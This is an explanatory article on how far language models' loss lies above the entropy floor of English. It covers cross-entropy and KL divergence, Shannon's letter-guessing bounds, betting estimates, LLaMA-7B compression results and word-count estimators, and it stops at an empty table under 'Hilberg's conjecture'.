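# How far language models remain from the entropy floor of text

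## What is the entropy floor of text?

A language model is a program that, given some text, assigns a probability to each thing that could come next. Developers train it on large amounts of writing, adjusting it to give higher probabilities to the continuations that authors actually chose. They measure success by the loss, a number that is lower when the model gave a higher probability to what came next. Larger models and more data have brought the loss down for years, but it cannot reach zero because people do not always continue the same words in the same way. The entropy floor of a source of text is the lowest average loss that any predictor could achieve on it. How far current models are above this floor matters for arguments that draw conclusions about real models from reasoning about a perfect predictor of text.

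The idea comes from information theory. In 1948 the engineer Claude Shannon, in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, proposed treating a source of messages as a stochastic process, a system that produces symbols one after another with probabilities that depend on the earlier symbols. He included written English among such sources. The proposal requires only a body of text in which some continuations of a given opening are more frequent than others, so it applies even though people don't choose their words at random. Telegraph engineers had already used this regularity by giving the shortest signal in their code, a single dot, to E, the most common letter in English.

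### Entropy, loss and the difference between them

For a very small source of text, we can write down every probability. Suppose a weather service's bulletins all contain the phrase "tomorrow will be", followed by "dry" in half of them, "wet" in a quarter and "windy" in a quarter. These shares form a probability distribution, p, over the next word.

The surprise of a word is minus the logarithm of its probability. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, so "dry" has a surprise of 1 bit and each of the other words 2 bits. Entropy is the average surprise under the true distribution:

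H(p) = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

For the bulletins this comes to 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits.

A model has no access to p and predicts with a distribution of its own, q. Suppose that q gives "dry" a quarter, "wet" a quarter and "windy" a half. The words still arrive with the frequencies in p, but the surprise at each now depends on q. The average is the cross-entropy loss, or "loss" for short:

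L(q) = −Σ p(x) log q(x)

Here it is 0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 1 = 1.75 bits, a quarter of a bit more than the entropy. Adding and subtracting Σ p(x) log p(x) on the right-hand side gives the general rule:

L(q) = −Σ p(x) log p(x) + Σ p(x) log [p(x)/q(x)] = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the extra loss from predicting with q when the true distribution is p. It is never negative. The natural logarithm of any positive number z is at most z − 1, so −KL = Σ p log(q/p) is at most Σ p(q/p − 1), which equals Σ q − Σ p and cannot exceed zero. The divergence is zero only when q matches p exactly. Entropy is therefore the floor of the loss, and the KL divergence is the amount by which the loss exceeds it.

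Four predictors of the same bulletins show how the height behaves.

| Probabilities for dry / wet / windy | Loss (bits) | Height above the floor (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 / 0.25 / 0.25 (the true ones) | 1.50 | 0 |
| 0.33 / 0.33 / 0.33 | 1.58 | 0.08 |
| 0.25 / 0.25 / 0.50 | 1.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.98 / 0.01 / 0.01 | 3.34 | 1.84 |

The predictor in the last row and the true distribution both give "dry" the highest probability, so both have a top-1 accuracy (the share of cases in which the single best guess is correct) of 50%. The predictor has a higher loss, however, because it gives almost no probability to words that do turn up, which the loss penalizes heavily.

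Real text has countless contexts, each with its own distribution over what follows, and the rule still holds when averaged over all of them. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) splits a language model's loss into two parts. The irreducible part is the average entropy of the next token given its context, which is the floor. The reducible part is the average KL divergence, which measures the model's distance from the floor and is zero only when the model matches the true distribution.

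Loss also determines how much storage space a text needs when a model is used to compress it. *An Estimate of an Upper Bound for the Entropy of English* (Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues, 1992) points out that arithmetic coding can turn any predictor into a compression program. The size of the compressed file is within two bits of the model's total loss on the text, measured in bits. A model with a loss of 1 bit per character can therefore compress a 1,000-character paragraph to about 1,000 bits. No lossless method can, on average, compress text to fewer bits than its entropy.

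### Tokens, bits, nats and perplexity

Most language models process text as tokens, each usually a common word or a piece of a rarer one, and predict one token at a time. The length of a token depends on the text and on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, which differs between model families. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) reports the number of characters per token for four models on nine collections of writing. For OLMo 2 1B, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the average was 4.79 characters on a large collection of web pages and 3.93 on poetry from Project Gutenberg.

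Researchers who train models usually take logarithms to base e, which gives the loss in nats. One nat is about 1.443 bits. Many papers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the loss in nats, or equivalently 2 raised to the loss in bits. Perplexity can be read as a number of equally likely options, so a fair die has a perplexity of 6. The bulletins have a perplexity of 2.83 at the floor, slightly below 3 because "dry" is more likely than the other two words. The overconfident predictor in the last row of the table has a perplexity of about 10, whereas giving the three possible words equal probability would result in a perplexity of 3.

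Converting a loss from nats per token to bits per character takes two steps. A loss of 2 nats per token is 2 × 1.443 = 2.89 bits per token. If the tokens average 4.5 characters, dividing by 4.5 gives about 0.64 bits per character. Valmeekam, Narayanan and colleagues (2023) prove in *LLMZip* that, for long texts with stable statistics, entropy per character equals entropy per token divided by the mean number of characters per token. The same performance on the same text can therefore be expressed as several different figures (the last row assumes six characters per word, including its space).

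| Unit | Loss in nats | Loss in bits | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character | 0.44 | 0.64 | 1.56 |
| Token (4.5 characters) | 2.00 | 2.89 | 7.4 |
| Word (6 characters) | 2.67 | 3.85 | 14.4 |

The 14.4 in one paper and the 7.4 in another reflect no difference in skill, despite the large gap between them. Figures per byte and per character also differ, because the usual encoding uses one byte for a plain English letter, two for an accented letter and three for a Chinese character. The difference is small for English and large for Chinese.

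The accuracy of a conversion from nats per token to bits per character depends on the figure used for characters per token. In *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026) measured a loss of 2.56 nats per token on 925 Reddit stories with Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. They judge this consistent with the classic estimate of about 1 bit per character, assuming three to four characters per token. The result is 1.23 bits per character at three characters per token and 0.92 at four. Likewise, a loss of 2 nats per token for OLMo 2 1B would mean 0.60 bits per character on the web pages and 0.73 on the poems.

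### Which text, how much context, which symbols

The entropy of English has a definite value only once we specify the source of the text, how much preceding text the predictor can see, and which symbols it must predict, so it is not a single constant.

More context can lower the floor, as the bulletins show. Suppose the sentence before "tomorrow will be" reports the air pressure, which is rising in half of the bulletins and falling in the other half. The next word is always "dry" after "rising", and is equally often "wet" or "windy" after "falling". The overall shares are the same as before, so the uncertainty is still 1.5 bits for a predictor given only the phrase. For a predictor also given the sentence before it, the uncertainty is zero half of the time and 1 bit the other half, which averages 0.5 bits. More context can never raise the floor, because a predictor can ignore it.

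*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) defines a separate floor for each context length n, equal to the entropy of the next token given the previous n tokens. This floor depends only on the text and decreases as n grows. Its limit, if there is one, is the entropy rate. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) describes the ideal predictor in the same way, with a loss that equals this conditional entropy at each context length and tends towards the entropy rate as the context lengthens. A training loss averages over every position in the model's window, from the first tokens, which have almost no preceding context, to the last, so its floor is the average of the floors at those positions.

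Language models predict text better when they have more context. Valmeekam and colleagues ran LLaMA-7B, which Meta released in 2023, on a million tokens of text8, a standard sample of Wikipedia reduced to lower-case letters and spaces. The loss was 0.914 bits per character with 31 tokens of context and 0.709 with 511.

The entropy floor depends on the source. A collection of copies of one licence agreement has a floor of almost zero, because the first few words determine the rest. How much the floor differs between ordinary kinds of writing has to be measured. Scheibner and colleagues ran OLMo 2 1B over web pages, English Wikipedia and poetry and found a markedly higher loss per character on the poems. Zhong and colleagues found the same pattern in other texts, with the lowest values for children's stories, higher values for fiction and the highest for modern poetry.

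These are differences in loss, and a model trained mostly on web pages could do badly on poems because it has seen few of them. Scheibner and colleagues say they cannot separate this explanation from a higher entropy floor. Zhong and colleagues offer a partial check. They had language models split each text repeatedly into a few coherent chunks, down to single tokens, and then estimated the number of branches per split that best described the resulting trees. It was two or three for the children's stories, four for fiction and six for poetry. Random trees with four branches per split have an entropy of about 2.5 nats per token, close to the 2.56 measured on the fiction, and the other genres matched roughly too. The check relies on trees drawn by language models, and it leaves out word choice and grammar. Still, it makes it more likely that poems have a higher floor than plain prose, and that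 lack of practice alone does not explain the gap.

The floor also depends on the choice of symbols. Brown and colleagues asked their model to predict all 95 printable characters, including capitals and punctuation, whereas text8 has 27 symbols. They attributed 0.04 bits per character to capitals and 0.02 to spacing, which are small amounts but still matter when estimates of the floor lie below 1 bit. With tokens, "Bedrock" might be one token or two, and a model spreads some probability over each way of splitting it. Scoring only one split makes the loss slightly too high as a measure of how well the model predicts the characters. The definition also sets no limit on how much computing the predictor may do, which matters for text whose continuation follows from a long calculation.

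### Inferring a floor that nobody can observe

The true probabilities were given for the bulletins, but nobody knows them for real text. Counting which tokens follow each context does not help, because OLMo's vocabulary of 100,278 tokens allows about 10^50 possible ten-token contexts, and nearly every long context occurs once or never. Researchers can, however, measure a model's loss. Because the KL divergence is never negative, any model's loss is an upper bound on the floor, and a better model gives a tighter bound. Brown and colleagues based their estimate on this principle.

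Brown and colleagues stress that the guarantee holds only if whoever builds the model has no knowledge of the test text. Otherwise, one could write a program that assigns probability one to that text and report a loss of zero. Even restricting the model to characters that appear in the test sample would have lowered their figure and made it worthless as a bound.

It is hard to find test text that was not in the training data of a model trained on much of the internet. Valmeekam and colleagues considered their result on text8 optimistic because text8 comes from Wikipedia, and LLaMA-7B's training data probably included the same articles. They repeated the test on a book that Project Gutenberg had released only in May 2023, and the loss rose from 0.709 to 0.842 bits per character. Some of the rise may come from the change of text, and parts of the book could have been online earlier, since it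 dates from 1924. Results also vary by chance, because the bound applies to the average over the whole source and a test covers only a sample. Across ten batches of 100,000 tokens from text8, the standard deviation was 0.023 bits per character.

One might hope to estimate the floor from the model's own uncertainty instead. Even a predictor at the floor is uncertain. In the bulletins without the pressure report, it gives "dry" a probability of one half, and "dry" follows half of the time. Statisticians call a predictor calibrated when its probabilities match frequencies in this way, so that events it gives a 70 percent chance happen 70 percent of the time. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues show that a calibrated model's loss equals the average entropy of its predictions.

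But a calibrated model is not necessarily at the floor. A forecaster who ignores the pressure report and always gives one half, one quarter and one quarter is calibrated, yet is one bit above the floor for someone who reads the report. An overconfident model's predictions can have less entropy than the true distribution. The predictions of the forecaster that put 98 percent on "dry" have an entropy of only 0.16 bits, far below the true 1.5. Scheibner and colleagues compared prediction entropy with loss in four real models. The two agreed closely at long contexts for three of them, while the fourth, Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, was more certain than its loss justified. They caution that a very good approximation to the true distribution would produce such agreement, but that other explanations exist. For example, a model could be calibrated but fail to use some of the information in its context, like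 the forecaster who ignores the pressure report.

Any new model can supply an upper bound on the entropy floor, but estimating how far the floor lies below that bound takes further assumptions. *Scaling Limit of the Random Language Model*, for instance, uses the measured loss of language models as a stand-in for the conditional entropy. Others fit a curve to the losses of models of increasing size and take the constant that the curve approaches as the floor. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues, whose analysis needs a value for the floor, name its uncertainty as the most important limitation of their results. They repeat their analysis for floors from 0.26 to 0.33 nats per byte, or about 0.38 to 0.48 bits. The oldest method uses people's guesses of the next letter instead of a model, and Shannon derived both a lower and an upper bound from such an experiment.

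## What did people guessing letters show about the entropy of English?

In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon used people as predictors because his tables of letter frequencies covered sequences of at most three characters. With the space counted as a character alongside the 26 letters, the tables gave English an entropy of 4.03 bits per character with no context, 3.32 bits given the preceding character, and about 3.1 bits given the preceding two. A list of word frequencies lowered the estimate to 2.14 bits, but it contained nothing about how one word affects the next. English speakers know a great deal about this, which is how they can finish someone else's phrase or spot a misprint. Shannon's experiment used their knowledge without asking them to state probabilities.

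### The guessing game

The subject knows a passage up to some point and guesses the next character, trying again after each wrong guess until one is right. The experimenter records the number of guesses, and the subject moves on to the next character with the correct text so far in view. In one passage of 102 characters, a subject needed one guess for 79 of them, two for 8, and more than five for another 8. Shannon considered this typical of a good subject with ordinary literary English, and found that scores were generally somewhat worse for newspapers, scientific writing and poetry. In a simpler version with one guess per character, the mistakes came mostly at the beginnings of words and syllables, where the text could continue in more ways.

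The resulting list of numbers contains all the information in the passage. To show this, Shannon imagined that the subject had an identical twin who would make the same guesses in the same situation. Suppose the twin receives only the numbers, beginning 1, 1, 1, 5. The twin's first guess at each of the first three characters must be right, because the subject's was. At the fourth character, the twin makes five guesses and keeps the fifth. Repeating this for each number recovers the whole passage. A complete list of the subject's guesses for every possible context would work as well as a twin.

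The numbers therefore encode the text. Given the context, each number is exactly as uncertain as the character it replaces. But the numbers are much easier to study, because most of the predictability of English shows up in how often the number 1 occurs.

### Two bounds from one tally

Let qᵢ be the share of characters for which the subject needed i guesses, and let F be the entropy of the next character given the context. Shannon proved that, for an ideal guesser,

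Σ i(qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) log i ≤ F ≤ −Σ qᵢ log qᵢ

where i runs from 1 to 27 and q₂₈ is zero. Suppose a subject guesses 16 characters and needs one guess for 8 of them, two for 4, three for 2 and four for 2. The shares are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125. The upper bound is the ordinary entropy of these shares:

0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.125 × 3 + 0.125 × 3 = 1.75 bits

In the lower bound, the term for i = 1 is zero because log 1 is zero, and the term for i = 3 is zero because the third and fourth shares are equal. The other two terms give:

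2 × (0.25 − 0.125) × 1 + 4 × (0.125 − 0) × 2 = 1.25 bits

The bounds differ because sources with different entropies can produce the same tally. In one source, every context allows four characters with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125, so the entropy is 1.75 bits. In another, a quarter of contexts allow only one character, a quarter allow two equally likely characters, and half allow four equally likely ones. Its entropy is 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.25 bits. In both sources, an ideal guesser would be right on the first guess in 50% of cases, on the second in 25%, and on the third and fourth in 12.5% each.

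Given the context, the guess numbers are as uncertain as the text, and ignoring the context can only make them more uncertain, so their entropy is an upper bound on the entropy of the text. This holds for any consistent guesser, however poor. A subject who ignored the context and always tried characters in order of their overall frequency in English would produce a correct but uninformative upper bound of 4.03 bits.

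For the lower bound, Shannon split the probabilities in each context into flat distributions, in which every possible character is equally likely. A mixture of distributions has at least as much entropy as its components have on average, so the average entropy of the flat distributions cannot exceed the true entropy. Adding up their contributions over all contexts gives the formula on the left. The argument assumes an ideal predictor who guesses characters in decreasing order of their true probability.

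Without that assumption, the lower bound can be far too high. A text that repeats one page of English over and over has an entropy of almost zero. But a subject who ignored the context would still produce a tally that matches ordinary letter frequencies, from which the formula would give a "lower bound" of 3.19 bits.

### Shannon's result

Shannon took his samples from Dumas Malone's biography *Jefferson the Virginian*. The subject guessed 100 samples of 15 characters, starting each from its first character, which gave results for contexts of up to 14 characters. In a similar test, the subject had 100 characters of context. The subject could consult a dictionary and tables of common letters, letter sequences and words. Shannon's only subject was his wife, according to *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment* (Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii, 2019), which repeated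 the experiment on a much larger scale.

| Preceding characters known | Right at first guess (%) | Lower bound (bits) | Upper bound (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 3.19 | 4.03 |
| 2 | 36 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| 7 | 66 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 13 | 72 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| 14 | 60 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 80 | 0.6 | 1.3 |

With 100 characters of context, the entropy of English appeared to be between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. Shannon described it as roughly one bit, compared with 4.75 bits for 27 equally likely characters.

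The rise between 13 and 14 characters of context shows how noisy the figures are. Shannon proved that neither bound can increase with more context when the guessing is ideal, and he attributed such irregularities to sampling error. Each row is based on only 100 characters, except the first, which he calculated from frequency tables. Characters that took many guesses were so rare that he spread their counts evenly over a range of ranks before calculating the bounds.

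The lower figure of 0.6 has a further weakness, which Shannon acknowledged. He proved the bound for an ideal predictor but applied it to a human one. Debowski (2018) likewise makes the estimate conditional on human guesses being close to the optimal strategy. Shannon argued that the bound is too low for an ideal predictor, since real contexts rarely offer a set of equally likely characters. He reported that rough calculations, which he did not print, showed that this more than offsets human mistakes. He may well be right, but his argument makes 0.6 an estimate rather than a proven limit. The figure also applies only to a context of 100 characters, and Shannon expected that structure extending over paragraphs and chapters might make English more predictable still.

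Matt Mahoney, in *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation*, tried to narrow the range by having a program play the game. A program's probabilities, unlike a person's, can be read directly, so he could calculate where its entropy fell between the two bounds given by its guesses. The program modelled letters but not words. Mahoney argued that knowledge of words would make some characters much easier to predict than others, which moves the entropy towards the lower bound, as in the second invented source above. He assumed that natural language lies less than 60 percent of the way up from the lower bound, and concluded that Shannon's figures imply an entropy below about 1.0 bit. A smoothed version of the data, with bounds of 0.68 and 1.43, implies a value below 1.1. Both conclusions depend on Shannon's assumption about human guessing and on Mahoney's assumption about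 how English differs from a simple model of it.

### Betting on the next character

The number of guesses a person needs shows how they ranked the possible letters, but not how confident they were. A subject might be fairly sure of E after "TH" in the middle of a sentence, but have only a hunch that a new sentence starts with T. Each counts as one guess if it is right. Cover and King (1978), in *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English*, recovered the missing information by having subjects bet on the next letter.

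Before each character, the player divides all of their capital among the 27 possibilities. The bet on the correct character pays 27 times the amount staked, and the other bets lose. If the player put a share b of the capital on the correct character, the capital grows by a factor of 27b. Starting from a capital of 1, it reaches the following amount after n characters:

Sₙ = 27ⁿ × b₁ × b₂ × … × bₙ

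Taking logarithms and dividing by n gives the average growth per character, which equals log₂ 27 minus the average of −log₂ b. That last average is the cross-entropy loss, with the player's shares in place of a model's probabilities. The loss can therefore be calculated from the final capital:

L = log₂ 27 − (1/n) log₂ Sₙ

Suppose a player stakes 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 of the capital on the correct character in three successive bets. The capital grows by factors of 24.3, 13.5 and 2.7, to about 886 times its original size. The base-2 logarithm of 886 is 9.79, or 3.26 per character, so the loss is 4.75 − 3.26 = 1.49 bits. A player who always spreads the money evenly keeps the same capital, so the loss is 4.75 bits.

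In the long run, the player's capital grows fastest when the share bet on each letter equals that letter's true probability, because the loss is then at its minimum. A player who always bet everything on the most likely letter would have nothing left after the first wrong prediction.

Shannon's bounds would generally stay on either side of the entropy even with unlimited guesses. Cover and King showed that the gambling estimate converges on the entropy if the player knows the true probabilities and the text comes from a source with stable statistics. No player knows the true probabilities of English, so for real people the method gives only an upper bound. Betting errors, such as gamblers' tendency to overrate long shots, raise the estimate. A player with otherwise exact probabilities who wastes a tenth of every stake on impossible characters adds 0.15 bits per character to it.

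In the first of Cover and King's experiments, 12 players bet on 75 characters from *Jefferson the Virginian*. They could read the book up to that point and spent about five hours each. Ren and colleagues report that individual results ranged from 1.29 to 1.90 bits per character. The average was 1.59. In the second experiment, two players bet on 220 characters from *Contact: The First Four Minutes*, a popular psychology book, and scored 1.26 and 1.30 bits per character.

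Later works give two figures for the 12 players as a group: 1.34 bits per character in Tune's *Information Theory* (2013) and 1.25 in Teahan and Cleary's *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models* (1996). The first comes from the average of the players' final capitals, which depends almost entirely on the best player. At 1.29 bits per character, that player would have turned one dollar into about 10⁷⁸ dollars, far more than most of the others would have won. Dividing this sum by 12 to get the average lowers its base-2 logarithm by 3.58, or 0.05 per character, which raises the estimate from 1.29 to 1.34. The figure of 1.25 comes from combining the players' predictions. The combination did better than any single player, which suggests that the players knew somewhat different things about the text or made different mistakes.

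Cover and King concluded that English has an entropy of about 1.3 bits per character, in good agreement with Shannon, though the agreement is with his upper bound. Both numbers come from very little text. The best player's total loss over the 75 characters was about 97 bits, so a single surprising word that added ten bits would have raised the result from 1.29 to 1.42. Choosing the best of 12 players after seeing the results also favours whoever was lucky.

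### Guessing on a larger scale

Repetitions of Shannon's game produced higher and more varied figures than his. Ren and colleagues list a 1968 study in which two subjects with 100 characters of context reached upper bounds of 1.63 and 1.67 bits. In a 1998 study they also list, the results of eight subjects reading four books ranged from 1.62 to 3.00 bits.

To get more data, Ren and colleagues ran the game on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They collected 172,954 predictions from 683 people on 225 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. They had also tried the betting method, but most participants gave up because they had to set odds for all 27 characters every time.

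Participants guessed better with more context. They were right on the first try less than 20 percent of the time at the first character of a sentence, and nearly 80 percent of the time with about 100 characters of context, much like Shannon's subject. Part of the improvement at later characters may come from the rules. A session ended when the participant had used as many guesses as the sentence had characters, so poor guessers and hard sentences dropped out. However, more than 85 percent of participants were still guessing at the 70th character, and the researchers based their estimates only on results up to that point.

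The lowest upper bound the researchers measured directly was 1.41 bits, at the 70th character. To estimate the value for unlimited context, they fitted a curve in which the bound falls towards a constant as a power of the context length. With all the data, the constant was 1.39 bits. A second formula that fitted equally well gave 1.35 bits. They add that their data do not rule out an entropy rate of zero.

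The large sample also let the researchers check how far off an estimate from a small one could be. They repeatedly drew 100 sessions at random and recalculated the estimate. The middle 90 percent of the results ran from 1.12 to 1.47 bits, so a single experiment of Shannon's size could have given almost any figure in that range. The average was 1.34, compared with 1.41 for samples of 1,000 sessions. Small samples give lower figures because they miss rare events. A character that takes 20 guesses may occur once in 500 cases, and a sample without one makes English look more predictable than it is. Shannon's upper bound may be too low for this reason, although he spread out the rare counts, which raised the figure.

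Ren and colleagues' final estimate was lower, at 1.22 bits. They obtained it by keeping only the 1,000 sessions with the fewest guesses per character, about half of the total. They had good reason to filter, since careless participants, or those with weak English, only loosen the bound. But guesses per character is very close to the quantity they wanted to estimate, so selecting on it keeps easy sentences and lucky runs as well as skilled guessers. It would also favour anyone who looked up the sentence online, which the researchers could not prevent. They could have avoided part of this problem by choosing good guessers based on some sentences and then scoring them on others. The safer upper bound is 1.41 bits, and the best human guessers could score well below it on these sentences.

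### Setting human figures beside a model's loss

A model's loss depends on the probability it gives each character, so it can't be compared directly with a bound from people's guesses. Even a perfect predictor's guesses can give an upper bound above the entropy, by half a bit in the second invented source. A model with a loss of 1.2 bits therefore may not have predicted better than a person whose guesses give an upper bound of 1.3 bits. Betting avoids this problem, but the betting results cover only a few hundred characters.

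The 27-symbol alphabet also affects the comparison, because it leaves out capitals, digits and punctuation, which most models have to predict. Shannon noted that spaces are almost completely redundant once the context includes a word or more, so counting them as characters lowers the entropy per character. With an average word length of 4.5 letters, an entropy of 1.3 bits per character with spaces corresponds to about 1.6 bits per letter without them.

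Most of the guessers also had very little context. Shannon's longest context of 100 characters is about 22 tokens of typical English, and the 70 characters in Ren and colleagues' estimates are about 16. Language models usually have far more, which lowers their loss considerably. Only Cover and King's players had a comparable amount, because they could read most of a book before placing a bet.

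## How low have machines pushed the estimate, and does it level off?

Most of Ren and colleagues' volunteers were worn out by repeatedly setting odds on all 27 characters. A computer program can do this for millions of characters, and its loss on text not used to build it is an upper bound on the entropy floor. Between 1992 and 2023, programs lowered this bound for English from 1.75 bits per character to below 1. Part of the drop came from using more context, which raises the question of whether entropy per character levels off as the context grows.

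### From word counts to a language model

Brown and colleagues at IBM built their 1992 model from 583 million words of text. More than a third came from the news agency United Press International. The rest included Canadian parliamentary debates, depositions from a court case, office letters, two encyclopedias and a collection of Sherlock Holmes stories. The model estimated the probability of each word mainly from the two words before it, using counts of three-word sequences, or trigrams. Many pairs of words are rare, so the model also used how often each word had followed the previous word alone and how common each word was overall. It gave the trigram counts more weight when the preceding pair had occurred more often in the training text.

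Brown and colleagues tested their model on the Brown Corpus, 5.96 million characters of samples from 500 documents first printed in 1961. The loss was 1.75 bits per character. Predicting the words accounted for 1.61 bits, and spelling out words missing from the model's vocabulary of 293,181 entries accounted for another 0.08. The model predicted each word from only the two before it, and Brown and colleagues thought people would probably predict better. Even so, a standard Unix compression program of the time needed 4.43 bits per character for the same text.

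Teahan and Cleary reached 1.46 bits per character in 1996 with prediction by partial matching, a compression method that predicts each character from what followed the same few characters earlier. They first trained the program on a large amount of other English. They also used 27 symbols instead of 95, so part of the drop from 1.75 reflects an easier task.

The bound fell much further in 2023, when Valmeekam and colleagues used LLaMA-7B as the predictor and measured 0.709 bits per character on text8 and 0.842 on a book from 1924. The trigram model had two words of context, while LLaMA-7B had up to 511 tokens, or almost 400 words.

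### How a predictor becomes a compressor

Valmeekam and colleagues also used arithmetic coding to turn LLaMA-7B into a working compression program. Arithmetic coding represents a whole text as a single number between 0 and 1. In the earlier weather bulletin example, "dry" has a probability of one half, and "wet" and "windy" have one quarter each. Suppose the next three bulletins are dry, dry and windy.

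The sender divides the range from 0 to 1 in proportion to the probabilities, so "dry" gets 0 to 0.5, "wet" 0.5 to 0.75 and "windy" 0.75 to 1. The first bulletin is dry, so the sender keeps 0 to 0.5 and divides it in the same proportions. The second is also dry, which leaves 0 to 0.25. The third is windy, which leaves the last quarter of that range, 0.1875 to 0.25. Every binary fraction that begins 0.0011 falls in this range, so the sender only has to send the four bits 0011. The receiver, who has the same probabilities and expects three bulletins, divides the range in the same way and checks at each step which part contains the number.

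Each word multiplies the range by the word's probability, and each halving of the range adds one bit to the message. The message's length is therefore the total surprise, 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 bits. If the sender and receiver both used poorer probabilities, one quarter each for "dry" and "wet" and one half for "windy", the same three words would take 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 bits.

With a language model, the probabilities change at every token, but the procedure is the same. LLaMA-7B with arithmetic coding compressed text8 to 0.710 bits per character, almost exactly the model's loss. Valmeekam and colleagues also tried a version closer to Shannon's guessing game, in which they stored only the rank of each token in the model's list of guesses and compressed the ranks with the zlib library. This took more space, 1.08 bits per character, partly because the ranks leave out how confident the model was.

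For comparison, they cite 1.4 bits per character for ZPAQ and 1.2 for paq8h, both specialised compression programs, on the full 100 megabytes of text8. The comparison is uneven because those programs start with no information about English and learn from the file as they go, whereas LLaMA-7B had already trained on a very large collection of text. The receiver also needs a copy of the model, whose seven billion parameters take up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes each.

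### Text that the model has already seen

When estimating entropy, it is fair to leave the model's size out of the bit count only if the model contains nothing specific to the test text. If a model has memorised a book, the sender can transmit the book in very few bits, because the receiver's copy of the model already contains the rest of the information. The model's loss on that book therefore does not bound the entropy of books in general.

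Even partial memorisation can distort the result. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.842 bits per character on new text, but has memorised 16 percent of a test file and has a loss close to zero on that part. Its average over the file would be 0.842 × (1 − 0.16) ≈ 0.71 bits per character. This would account for the whole gap between LLaMA-7B's results on the 1924 book and on text8, whose Wikipedia articles were probably in the training data. But encyclopedia articles may also be easier to predict than the book, which is a collection of Texan legends.

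One remedy is to test models on text written after their training data ends. Scheibner and colleagues included BBC news articles for this reason, since each one is dated. Another is to use a model whose training data is public, such as OLMo 2, so anyone can search it for the test text. New text may still repeat old passages, such as quotations and standard legal wording, but this repetition is part of what makes the new text predictable.

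Other features of a test can make the loss too high. The text8 file has no capitals or punctuation, and Valmeekam and colleagues removed them from the book as well. LLaMA-7B, however, had learned from ordinary text. They acknowledge that this may have put the model at a disadvantage, and that it might have predicted the letters of the original book better.

### Estimating the floor from word counts

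A loss of 0.842 bits is an upper bound on the floor, but it doesn't show how much lower the floor is. In *Entropy Rate Estimation for Markov Chains with Large State Space*, Han, Jiao and colleagues (2018) tried to estimate the floor itself, without a language model. For each context, their method collects the words that follow it throughout the text and estimates their entropy. It then averages these estimates, giving more weight to common contexts.

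The simplest version of this method gives estimates that are too low. If a three-word phrase occurs only once in the data, only one word follows it, so the phrase appears to determine the next word completely. Han and colleagues therefore used an estimator that corrects for words that could have followed but did not appear. They applied it to about 740 million words of Google's One Billion Word corpus and to the Penn Treebank, which has 1.2 million words.

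| Preceding words known | One Billion Word (bits per word) | Penn Treebank (bits per word) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.85 | 10.62 |
| 1 | 7.52 | 6.68 |
| 2 | 5.52 | 3.44 |
| 3 | 3.46 | 1.50 |

The best language model they cite for the One Billion Word corpus had a loss of 4.55 bits per word, and they estimated the floor at 3.46. They concluded that models were still at least 0.89 bits per word above the floor, although the difference between those two figures is 1.09. They wrote "at least" because using more than three words of context would lower the floor further. The model's loss corresponds to a perplexity of 23, equivalent to choosing among 23 equally likely words, and the estimated floor corresponds to a perplexity of 11.

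Their mathematical guarantees assume that text is a Markov chain, in which the next word depends only on a fixed number of preceding words. They also assume that the chain is reversible, so that any two words are as common in one order as in the other. English violates this, since "of the" is very common and "the of" is not. The guarantees also require a very large sample. The One Billion Word corpus has 2.4 million distinct words, for which the formula gives a scale of about 390 billion words even with a single word of context, more than 500 times the size of the corpus.

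Han and colleagues respond that the formula covers the worst case and that real language is much easier. To check this, they repeated the estimates on random parts of the corpus. Without context, 0.04 percent of the corpus was enough to get within 0.1 bits of the final figure. With one preceding word it took 10 percent, and with two it took 54 percent. They give no such result for three preceding words, the context length used for the figure of 3.46.

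The Penn Treebank results suggest that the correction fails when contexts become rare. An entropy of 1.50 bits would mean that three words of context narrow the next word down to the equivalent of about three options, which is hard to believe. The best model at the time had a loss of 5.96 bits on that corpus. The estimates for the two corpora differ by only 0.23 bits without context, but by almost two bits with three words of context. Differences between the texts may explain some of this gap, but an estimator that overstates how predictable rare phrases are would also produce one. The figure of 3.46 bits may be too low for the same reason. Han and colleagues found that resampling the One Billion Word corpus changed the estimates by less than 0.001 bits, but resampling measures random variation and would not reveal a consistent bias.

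Results from later models offer an indirect check on the estimate of 3.46 bits per word. With 31 tokens of context, or about 24 words, LLaMA-7B had a loss of 0.914 bits per character on text8, which is about 5.5 bits per word. That is two bits above the estimate, even though the model had eight times as much context as the estimate allows for. The texts differ, and a better model might close some of the gap, but this result makes it more likely that the estimate is too low.

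*Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (2026) also avoids language models, and estimates the entropy of English prose from Project Gutenberg at 0.77 bits per character with a 27-symbol alphabet. The method counts which characters follow each string of characters, drops strings that occur too rarely, and merges strings that have similar continuations. It gave 0.74 bits for long prose written by GPT-5. Like the estimate by Han and colleagues, the Gutenberg figure is not an upper bound, and counts from a limited sample can make text look more predictable than it is. A program that predicted new prose this well from such counts would far outperform paq8h, which compresses text8 to 1.2 bits per character, so 0.77 may also be an underestimate.

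### Hilberg's conjecture

The tests of LLaMA-7B show how much each increase in context lowered the loss, in bits per character.

| Tokens of context | text8 | 1924 book |
|---|---|---|
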